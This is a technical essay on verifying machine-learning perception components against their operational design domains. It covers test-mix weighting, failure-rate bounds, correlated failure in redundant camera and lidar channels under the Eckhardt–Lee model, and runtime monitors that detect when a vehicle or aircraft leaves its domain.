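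Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aviation standards and guidance contained no process for verifying that data cover a component's ODD. A joint aviation standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, may supply one, and Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026. Werner and colleagues' method uses structured tables to derive the component's domain from the system's. When they applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system, it gave a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same task. Two competent teams can evidently write different ODDs for the same component, so data that fully cover one may only partly cover the other.

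### The mix of cases inside the boundary

Even perfect coverage of a domain does not show how well a component works. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an invented example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker promises 90% accuracy in Germany. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures, all within the domain.

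| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Real mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it. Neither made a mistake in running the test, and both covered dogs and cats. If *w* is the share of demands that belong to a class and *a* is the accuracy on that class, the overall accuracy is

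$$A = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

A boundary determines which classes are in the sum, but it does not determine their shares. In environmental qualification the shares hardly matter, because a transmitter must survive the pipe break whether one occurs once in a century or once in a million years.

The testers could correct their results by weighting them according to the real mix, and both would then get 90.7%. Re-weighting reduces precision. The first tester's figure for dogs is based on only 100 pictures, but dogs make up 43% of the real mix. By the usual formula, the sampling error of the re-weighted score is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a test that used the real mix from the start.

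Wiesbrock addresses this by specifying in the ODD itself how often each class of conditions occurs. An engineer lists the things that can occur in the domain and their possible properties, which together define the classes, and gives each class a probability. If three in seven pictures show a dog and a third of the dogs are black, one test in seven should show a black dog. Real conditions depend on one another. For example, there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days and gentler curves on high-speed railway lines. Writing out the probability of every combination would be unmanageable, so the engineer gives the overall frequency of each property and a simple function for each dependency, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation.

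The classes should be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real mix is better than none. The probabilities must be estimated from sources such as traffic counts or expert judgement, and an error in them directly affects the result.

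Testing with the correct mix of conditions can also hide a serious weakness. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock therefore recommends setting and testing the requirement for each group separately, using the mix of other conditions within that group.

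### How much a failure-free test supports

Once the test cases follow the real mix, statistics can turn a count of failures into a bound on the failure rate. The simplest case is a test without any failures. A component that fails with probability *p* on each independent demand gets through *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure probability that a tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

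$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent demands can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. If a pedestrian detector handles 3,000 independent demands without a failure, the tester can claim at that confidence level that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

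That claim applies to the average over the mix. If the 3,000 demands are spread evenly over the 144 combinations of the simplified drone ODD, each combination gets about 21, which is only enough to show that its failure rate is below about 14%. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 for every combination would take 432,000 demands without a failure.

The demands must also be independent, which images from one recording are not. Belcaid and colleagues point out that several images of one drone's intrusion count as one intrusion. If 3,000 images came from 100 flights, and the network got each flight entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would contain only 100 independent demands. The bound would then be 3%, thirty times weaker than with 3,000 independent demands.

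A tester will seldom see no failures at all. The drone detector's requirements allow it to miss up to 20% of drones, so a large test would probably contain many misses, and the tester would estimate the rate instead. For rare failures, Wiesbrock gives the required number of tests as

$$n \geq \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat{p}$$

where *p̂* is the measured failure rate, *d* is the permitted error in it, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within half its value takes about 15,400 tests. EQ avoids such numbers through its physical argument. A network's ODD does not supply a comparable one, so the claim rests on the number and choice of test cases.

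### The two practices side by side

The table compares the steps of EQ with those of specifying and testing a component's ODD, and marks the steps without a counterpart.

| Step | Environmental qualification | ODD verification of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what needs evidence | List the equipment that performs or could disable a safety function | Break the system into functions and identify those that learned components perform |
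| Describe the conditions | Calculate heat, pressure, radiation and other stresses at the item's location | Allocate the system's domain to the component and restate it as properties of data |
| Estimate how often conditions occur | **No counterpart:** the item must survive the accident however rare it is | Give the probability of each class of cases |
| Add margin | Raise the severity of the test by recommended amounts | **No agreed counterpart:** designers may choose a wider domain than the system needs |
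| Choose what to test | One or a few sample units | One trained network, with each type of sensor and processor that will run it |
| Reproduce the end of life | Age the sample before the accident test | **No counterpart** for the network, whose parameters do not wear |
| Apply the worst case | Use one profile that covers milder accidents | **No counterpart:** test ordinary, extreme and combined conditions |
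| Judge the result | The item performs its function throughout the test | The failure rate is below a target with stated confidence |
| Connect the evidence | Link the item, its location, the accident profile and the test | Link the system's conditions, the component's parameters and the data |

EQ's use of margin has a partial equivalent in ODDs, since Kaakai and colleagues allow a component's domain to be larger than the system's to provide robustness. A designer could train and test a detector on darker images than the ODD permits. But good results outside the boundary do not show that the component works everywhere inside it. Margin and the worst-case test both depend on ranking environments by severity, which is one of the four conditions behind EQ's argument. That ranking may not hold for a network, which may perform worse on a faint shadow on a bright day than on a dark evening.

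EQ has to assume that factory units resemble the one tested. This is less of a problem for learned components because every copy of a network has the same parameters. If the inputs and the arithmetic are also the same, a test of one copy applies to the whole fleet, and no margin is needed to cover small differences between units. For the same reason, a second copy that receives the same input adds no protection against the network's own mistakes.

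The sensors and processors around the network vary. Lenses collect dirt, new cameras vary slightly from one unit to the next, and the network in the product often differs slightly from the one engineers trained. Belcaid and colleagues trained their detector in one software framework, then exported its structure and parameters and ran it in another. They also stored its numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, which cut the calculation time for each section of an image from 20 to 15 milliseconds. Rounding can push a drone's borderline score below the detection threshold, so testers have to repeat the test on the version and hardware that will go into service. The team could trace their network's calculations only as far as Nvidia's drivers and processor, whose workings they could not inspect.

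## What limiting the domain does to the chance of joint failure

Testing inside the ODD can give separate failure rates for the camera and lidar networks. To calculate from those rates the chance that both miss the same pedestrian, an engineer also has to know how the failures are spread over the demands. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out this relationship for computer programs in a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write it to one specification and letting the versions vote on each output. Their model shows when separately written programs would also fail independently.

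### Uneven difficulty

The model starts from the population of programs that programmers might write to the specification. For a demand *x*, the difficulty function θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that fail on *x*. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors.) If an engineer picks two programs independently at random, each fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and both fail with probability θ(*x*)².

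But demands vary. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call the probabilities with which different demands arise the demand profile, and stress that a reliability figure holds only for a particular operating environment. Averaging θ over the profile gives *p*, the failure probability of one program. Averaging θ² gives the probability that both programs fail. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, and the gap between them is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one demand to another:

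$$P(\text{joint failure}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.26. It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

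Two programs therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for every demand that can arise, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. If θ varies, failures can be far from independent even when θ is low for every demand. In one of their hypothetical examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures in any program, the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail, and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. By their formula, two such programs would fail together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as if they failed independently. A majority vote among five such programs would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if they failed independently.

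Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a similar model that R. P. Hughes published for hardware in 1987. In Hughes's model, θ is the probability that a component of a given type fails in a given environment. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. The probability that the other pump fails, given that one has failed, is

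$$P(\text{other fails} \mid \text{one has failed}) = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p}$$

To apply the model to neural networks, we can take the population to be all the networks that a training procedure might have produced, with different starting parameters or different samples of data. Littlewood explains that a particular program either always fails on a given input or never does. The same is true of a trained network if its input and arithmetic stay the same, so the randomness is in which network the training produces. The difficulty θ depends on how engineers develop the channels as well as on the scene. If both channels learn from the same recorded drives, the population contains only networks trained on those drives, and a sight that is rare in the recordings can have a high θ even if it is easy to see.

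The formula gives an average over all the pairs an engineer might have picked, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an entry test and then ran on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The team traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

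On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have failed on fewer than one. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed in the test, but nobody could have known which ones without running them all on the same inputs.

### Channels developed in different ways

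Camera and lidar networks do not come from one population. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method has its own difficulty function, so a demand that is hard for method A may be easy for method B. On a demand *x*, both programs fail with probability θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*)θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*). Averaging over the demands replaces the variance with a covariance:

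$$P(\text{joint failure}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. For two programs from a single population, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so at best they fail independently on average. Channels from different populations can do better than that.

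Suppose half of a vehicle's demands occur by day and half at night. The camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 19 in 1,000 at night. Sunlight interferes with the lidar, so the lidar network misses 19 in 1,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. Each network misses 10 in 1,000 overall, so two independent networks would both miss the same pedestrian 100 times in a million. By the formula, the camera and lidar networks both miss the same pedestrian 19 times in a million, and two camera networks would do so 181 times.

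Littlewood applied the same idea to hardware, using invented failure records for a system with two components of type A and two of type B. He estimated that two A components would fail together with probability 0.091, two B components with probability 0.076, and one of each with probability 0.066. The mixed pair was therefore less likely to fail together than either matched pair, but if its components had failed independently, the probability would have been 0.029. He thought negative covariance might be very rare in practice.

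In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments on conventional software in which using diverse versions reduced failures by one or two orders of magnitude on average. If failures were independent, adding a second channel that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce them by three. One explanation they give is that separate developers make similar mistakes because the problem itself is hard. They recommend that designers of vehicles with learned components not assume that failures are independent.

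### Excluding a condition

An ODD leaves θ unchanged for each demand but changes the demand profile. Excluded demands drop out of the average, and the remaining demands gain weight in proportion. Littlewood points out that how components behave in each environment and how often each environment occurs are separate kinds of evidence. An engineer who has both can recalculate the chance of joint failure for a new mix of environments, including one narrowed by an ODD.

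In the following invented example, both channels have the same difficulty function θ, as two networks of the same type would. Each condition adds its share of demands multiplied by θ to the chance that a given channel fails, and its share multiplied by θ² to the chance that both fail.

| Condition | Share of demands | θ | Contribution to channel failure | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
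| Clear weather | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.000036 |
| Dense fog | 1% | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.0077** | **0.0025** |

Independent channels with a failure rate of 0.0077 would fail together on about 59 demands in a million. These channels fail together on about 2,540, or 43 times as many. Fog accounts for 65% of each channel's failures but more than 98% of the joint failures.

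If the maker excludes dense fog and the vehicle reliably stays out of it, each channel's failure rate falls to 0.0027, a little over a third of what it was. The chance of joint failure falls 68-fold, to 0.000037. An engineer who looked only at the separate channel results would greatly underestimate this benefit. The channels still fail together five times as often as independent channels would, because rain is twenty times as difficult as clear weather.

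Excluding fog also makes extra channels more useful. In the original domain, a third channel of the same type would only halve the chance of joint failure, since it too would fail on half the demands in fog. Without fog, a third channel would reduce that chance about fifty-fold.

Excluding a condition in which each channel fails more often than average can still raise the rate of joint failure. Suppose the maker excluded rain and kept fog. Each channel's failure rate would fall from 0.0077 to 0.0065, but the rate of joint failure would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0027. This is because the two channels fail together on only 400 demands per million in rain, compared with 2,540 per million over the whole domain, so removing rain raises the average. The vehicle would have slightly fewer joint failures in total, but only because it would drive less. An exclusion lowers the rate of joint failure only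 if the channels fail together more often in the excluded condition than in the domain as a whole.

When channels compensate for each other's weaknesses, excluding some conditions from the domain may not reduce joint failure. If the maker of the day-and-night vehicle restricted it to daylight, excluding half of its demands, the camera network's failure rate would fall from 10 in 1,000 to one in 1,000, but the lidar network's would rise from 10 in 1,000 to 19 in 1,000. Joint failure would remain at 19 in a million, because it was the same by day and at night.

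### A condition missing from the list

Now suppose the weather ODD excludes fog, but one in 1,000 of the remaining demands involves a condition that nobody listed, perhaps steam rising from a street vent. Let θ be 0.5 there, as it was in fog. The probability of joint failure rises nearly eightfold, from 0.000037 to 0.00029, although each channel's own failure rate rises only from 0.0027 to 0.0032.

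Testing each channel separately might well miss the change. In 40,000 demands that represent real driving, including the steam, each channel would fail about 129 times instead of 109, and chance can produce a difference almost that large. If the tester ran both channels on the same 40,000 demands and counted the joint failures, they would find about 11 instead of one or two.

The same problem can exist within a listed condition. The figure of 0.001 for clear weather is itself an average. If every clear-weather demand has that difficulty, the channels fail together on one clear-weather demand in a million. But suppose every network fails on the same one in 1,000 clear-weather demands, such as those in which a child is completely hidden until the last moment, and no network fails on the others. The average is still 0.001, but the channels fail together on one clear-weather demand in 1,000.

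The total variance of θ is the variance between the listed conditions plus the average variance within them. Separate failure rates for clear weather and rain let an engineer estimate the variance between those conditions, but not the variance within each one. The finer classes that Wiesbrock recommends would reduce this unmeasured variance but not eliminate it.

### Proving that the correlation is low

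Engineers seldom know θ for individual demands, but they can calculate a correlation from the record of which demands each channel failed on. Gottschalk and colleagues use the Pearson correlation ρ, which is zero if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two channels with the same small failure probability *p*,

$$p_{\text{system}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

For channels from one population, this is Eckhardt and Lee's formula in another form, with ρ equal to Var(θ)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). In the weather example, ρ is about 0.32 with fog in the domain, 0.011 without it, and 0.086 once the unlisted condition appears. The formula closely resembles the beta-factor approximation, with ρ in place of β, so a beta factor estimated in one domain may be badly wrong in another, even if the channels are the same. Littlewood raised a related doubt, that beta might rise as engineers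 improve individual components, and found little hard evidence about it.

The ρ*p* term limits how much redundancy can reduce testing. If the system must fail less than once in a million demands, independent channels could each fail once in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues call extremely weak, each may fail only about once in 10,000, so the failure-free test of each channel grows from about 3,700 demands to about 37,000. However strict the target, at this correlation testing the channels separately can reduce the number of demands by at most about 100-fold compared with testing the whole system directly.

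Gottschalk and colleagues used German road deaths in 2019 to calculate how many labelled images it would take to test a perception system for automated driving. In their most favourable scenario, testing the system directly takes 1.5 trillion images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, the number is about 37 billion, which includes an allowance for testing each channel on its own data and at higher confidence.

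Even this reduction in testing depends on showing that the correlation is low. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of demands on which both channels were tested. To get the full benefit of independence in the one-in-a-million example, the tester must show that ρ is no larger than about *p*, or 0.001. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this takes about 2.7 million paired demands even if the true and measured correlations are both exactly zero, compared with about three million to test the whole system directly.

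Showing that the correlation between camera and lidar failures is at most 0.01 still takes a lot of testing. At that correlation, the lidar network fails on about one in 100 of the demands on which the camera network fails. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 camera failures, with no lidar failure on any of the same demands, to show with 95% confidence that the proportion is no higher. If the camera network fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting 300 failures takes about three million demands. The tester could find camera failures faster by searching for difficult scenes, but would then have to show that those scenes are typical of the ones on which the camera network fails on the road.

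### Why a qualified pump is different

In Hughes's model, environmental qualification and an ODD change different parts of the average. A nuclear plant cannot exclude pipe breaks, so steam stays in the demand profile, and the type test provides evidence that θ is close to zero in steam for every unit of the design. An ODD that excludes fog removes it from the demand profile, but the networks still perform as badly in fog as before.

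The two kinds of evidence differ more inside the boundary. If θ is below some small limit for every demand in an environment, the probability of joint failure there is at most that limit multiplied by *p*, the average of θ. A successful type test supports such a limit. Testing a network inside its ODD bounds *p* but doesn't measure Var(θ).

Evidence about the hardest demands would narrow the gap. If engineers could show that each channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands and that no demand in the domain has a θ above 0.01, the probability of joint failure would be below ten in a million, even without assuming independence. Littlewood considered the software models largely conceptual because a real project can afford only two or three versions, too few to estimate θ. Estimating θ may be easier for networks, since engineers can train many copies of a small one and count how many fail on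 each test image. This would give them estimates for the images they had, but those images might not include the unlisted condition in the weather example.

Improving the channels can also change how closely their failures coincide. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen if engineers retrain the camera and lidar networks on failures from the same test drives. Both networks would improve in the situations those drives covered, and their remaining failures might be concentrated in the situations the drives missed.

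Littlewood argues that engineers should make only conservative claims about a safety-critical system's reliability when they cannot measure what redundancy has achieved in it. If testers have verified two channels only separately, the conservative estimate of their joint failure rate is the failure rate of the better channel, which gives no credit for the other.

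## Unclear domain boundaries and the monitors that watch them

In the weather example, excluding dense fog made joint failure 68 times less likely, but only if the vehicle reliably stayed out of it. To do that, the vehicle or its operator must be able to tell when fog is dense enough to be excluded. The objection that ODD boundaries are fuzzy covers three separate problems. The ODD's wording may be vague, so that two engineers disagree about whether a road is urban. The wording may be exact, but the vehicle may have no instrument that measures the condition. Or the ODD may describe the world in human terms that have little to do with what makes the network fail.

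### Vague words

"Light rain" becomes testable once it is defined numerically. The ISO 34503 taxonomy, as reproduced in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), measures rain in millimetres per hour, with one band running from 2.5 to 7.6. If engineers write the ODD in a formal language such as Pkl, a program can check whether a test scenario stays within the limits. The limits can also come from testing. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts with limits aligned with industry guidance and refines them using decision trees, which learn thresholds from simulated runs.

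No natural scale measures how urban a road is, but a manufacturer can replace the term "urban road" with a mapped list of streets. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), some of the vagueness comes from the field's own vocabulary, because standards never properly defined the wider operational domain from which an ODD is selected.

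A careful list can still be ambiguous about what it omits. A restrictive ODD allows only what it lists, while a permissive one allows everything except what it lists. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the OpenODD format lets a writer choose a mode for the whole domain or for single attributes. Two readers could therefore interpret the same omission in opposite ways. Steam from a street vent, the unlisted condition in the previous section, would be inside a permissive weather ODD and outside a restrictive one. But a monitor that checks only the listed attributes would let the vehicle drive on in either case, because rain, fog and light would all be within their limits.

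### Conditions that the vehicle cannot measure

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, give a clear example. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and its ODD has four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is in the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The runway is fully visible.
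- It is clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The cone consists of six numerical ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. The team's monitor checks only the cone, because satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply those numbers in flight, whereas the images came without any record of weather or lighting. Checking that the runway is fully visible would be harder, because a monitor would first have to find the runway, which is the job of the network it is supposed to protect.

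A monitor may not be able to measure even a simple quantity directly. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a network that detects people on an air-taxi landing pad. The aircraft's height above the ground matters because it determines how many pixels a person fills. But the flight controller reported altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain height, which it read from a map. An error in the map would shift the monitored boundary even if every sensor worked correctly.

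### The domain people describe and the one the network handles

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise an objection that better wording and better sensors would not meet. They begin with ordinary engineering, where a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, specifies the environment in which the system will operate. A machine might be safe within some range of temperatures and have restrictions in high humidity. Engineers design the physical parts for that range, and a simple sensor can detect when conditions leave it. The human operator also understands the environment much as the designers do, and can act when the system is outside it.

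Ryan and McDermid argue that a learned component has neither support. A network receives arrays of numbers without understanding the context, and its performance is very uncertain even inside the domain it was designed for. In one of their examples, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. Another is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The driving system kept reclassifying the pedestrian, lost her trajectory and did not warn the distracted safety driver.

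They conclude that formalising the ODD, tightening it, testing more edge cases and adding training data will "plug a few more holes" at best. The extra work may even do harm if it creates false confidence. They warn against assuming that fog and rain, which are hard for people, will be hard for a network in the same way. They would use the human description of the domain to design the network, then probe the network to find the domain it actually handles. Engineers would deal with the gaps elsewhere in the system where possible, and retrain only when a gap was too dangerous to leave and they had no better remedy.

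The argument shows that the two domains can differ, but not by how much. Developers normally choose training data to represent the ODD, which should bring a network's abilities closer to the human description. The proposed remedy is also untested. Someone would have to translate a network's internal representation into conditions a safety engineer can use, and each retraining might change the result. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this would be.

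### Drawing the boundary from recorded conditions

Engineers who struggle to write down how conditions combine can try to derive the boundary from data instead. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each measurable condition as one axis of a space. Each recorded condition that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor point. Any other condition *x* has a similarity to anchor *i* that is 1 at the anchor and falls smoothly towards zero with distance:

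$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{x_k - x_{ik}}{w_{ik}}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *k* runs over the axes, and *w* is a width that determines how quickly the similarity falls along each axis. The method sets the widths from the spacing between neighbouring anchors, so closely spaced anchors get widths that bridge the gaps between them and isolated anchors get much narrower ones. It then combines the similarities into one degree of membership, which Christensen and colleagues call affinity:

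$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The formula is the same as the one for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so several moderately close anchors can add up to strong support. A condition is inside the ODD if α(*x*) is at least a threshold ζ.

For example, a vehicle might have only three recorded conditions: 120 km/h on a dry road, 90 km/h in rain of 4 mm/h, and 60 km/h in rain of 8 mm/h. The table shows the affinity of two new conditions, using widths of 3 mm/h for rain and 20 km/h for speed.

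| New condition | Similarity to dry, 120 km/h | Similarity to 4 mm/h, 90 km/h | Similarity to 8 mm/h, 60 km/h | Affinity α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/h, 105 km/h | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 8 mm/h, 120 km/h | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

An ODD written as two separate ranges, rain up to 8 mm/h and speeds from 60 to 120 km/h, would admit both conditions. The second has a low affinity because nobody has recorded driving that fast in heavy rain.

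To choose ζ, engineers set aside some in-domain records that are not anchors and decide what share of in-domain cases they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they set aside 99 records and accept 10%, they use the tenth lowest affinity among those records as the threshold. If that value is 0.60, the threshold admits the first condition in the table and excludes the second. A new in-domain record is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with a probability of at most 10%. This holds only if the new record comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99. A limit of one in 1,000 would require at least 999 records.

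Wrongly excluding a condition makes the vehicle less available, but wrongly admitting one is dangerous, and the budget does not limit that error. Engineers can add known bad conditions. The method then narrows the influence of nearby anchors until the affinity at each of those points is below a cap, but this guarantees exclusion only at the points the engineers supplied.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew. With a 10% budget, it wrongly excluded 9.9% to 10.4% of in-domain cases. Across all the budgets tested, it excluded 93.6% to 99.8% of out-of-domain cases. The choice of threshold was critical in a domain with only five dimensions, where a fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the outside points because the useful thresholds were very close to 1.

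They also applied it to the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. With a 10% budget, more than 99% of the test points that the method admitted were inside the known domain. But it admitted only 59% of the in-domain test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% budget applies to conditions drawn from the recorded mix, and many of the test points were in parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover. The chance that the method excludes a permitted but unusual situation is therefore much higher than 10%.

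The kernel method handled holes in the domain well. In one experiment, the excluded region contained states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the anchors, wrongly included 54.7% of held-out points from that region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the team supplied examples of excluded states.

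An affinity score replaces vague words with a reproducible rule, and it captures combinations of conditions that separate ranges miss. It still covers only the conditions that engineers chose as axes, so steam from a vent would not affect the score if no axis registered it. As Christensen and colleagues point out, the scores also depend on where data are dense, not on where operation is safe. If both of a vehicle's networks regularly failed in recorded drizzle, drizzle would still be in the domain. The team did not test what happens when conditions in service differ from those in development, or when records are mislabelled.

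### A boundary that can be exact

Some domains have a boundary that can be checked without judgement. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a preprint on checking the answers of language models, gives the example of a program that finds every solution of a polynomial equation with real coefficients and no power higher than four. Anyone can read the highest power off the equation before running the program. Yin requires a domain to be defined by a test of this kind, declared in advance. Defining the domain as "whatever the solver happens to solve" would be circular, because the solver would then be complete by definition.

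The definition of a network's actual domain can become circular in the same way. Dario and colleagues define the model scope as the set of all inputs on which a network is correct, and note that this is purely theoretical, since finding it would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. A list of inputs that the network had handled correctly would give no rule for new ones, so Ryan and McDermid's interrogation would have to yield conditions that a monitor could check without already knowing the answer.

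Yin also suggests testing a declared boundary with cases just outside it, where the claim should fail if the boundary is accurate. For equations, this test gives a clear result. For a camera network, rain just over the limit might make no difference, because the limit was only a person's estimate of where problems begin.

### What the monitors catch

A vehicle needs a way to detect when it is leaving its ODD. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of runtime check. An ODD monitor compares conditions with the stated rules, usually with data from other sensors. An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data. A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs.

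Torens and colleagues tested the first two in flight. They flew a six-rotor drone over a German airfield, with mannequins in place of people. The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and positions inside mapped fences. Six of the 12 flights broke at least one of these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In 587 hand-labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. When they counted only images inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

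The runway study gave a very different result. Dario and colleagues ran their detector on 2,212 synthetic images, and it made an error on 20.2% of them. The error rates in this table are calculated from their counts of how many images with and without detector errors each monitor rejected.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
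| None | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
| ODD rules | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope monitor | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

The ODD rules rejected a fifth of the images, but the network was almost as likely to be wrong on the images they accepted. The three monitors together caught about half the errors, mostly because they rejected two images in five. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

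The two studies probably differ because one limit is more closely related to its network's weaknesses than the other. A person seen from 80 metres fills far fewer pixels than one seen from 40, so height directly affects the detector. The runway detector was trained on 22 runways and faced 79 new ones in the test. If its errors came mainly from unfamiliar runways, a check on the aircraft's position would not find them. That would be the kind of mismatch Ryan and McDermid describe, although the study did not test this explanation. The runway study's monitor also checked only the approach cone, and the team counted a detection as correct only if it closely matched the runway's true outline.

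### Leaving the domain

An alarm is useful only if a safe response follows. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes the usual requirement that a fallback start when the system can no longer meet the demands of its ODD. A remote driver serving as the fallback needs a stable network connection, and this need can split the usable area into disconnected parts. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) explains that a monitor can also detect an approaching limit and restrict what the vehicle does, perhaps by slowing it, before a stop becomes necessary.

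In the drone tests, a safety switch marked the detector's output as untrustworthy whenever a monitor raised an alarm, and the pilot, who still saw the camera image, would take over. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels, so that the pilot has time to react before the aircraft leaves the ODD. Road vehicles also need early warning. A vehicle that brakes steadily from 30 metres per second to a stop in ten seconds covers 150 metres, so it must detect a fog bank at least that far ahead to stop before entering it. A monitor that only measures the air around the vehicle would raise the alarm after both pedestrian detectors had entered the fog.

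The weather example shows how accurate the monitor must be. In that example, 1% of demands occurred in dense fog, where both channels failed on one demand in four. If the monitor misses one foggy demand in ten, the rate of joint failure is about eight times as high as with perfect exclusion. If it misses one in 100, the rate is still about two thirds higher than with perfect exclusion. These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the channels' mistakes.

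### A monitor can share the cause

That assumption may fail if the monitor uses the same sensor as a channel. If the monitor misses one foggy demand in 100, and both channels fail on exactly those missed demands, joint failures are nearly four times as frequent as with perfect exclusion, instead of 1.7 times. This might happen if condensation on a lens degraded both the camera network and a camera-based fog check, while the fog itself degraded the lidar.

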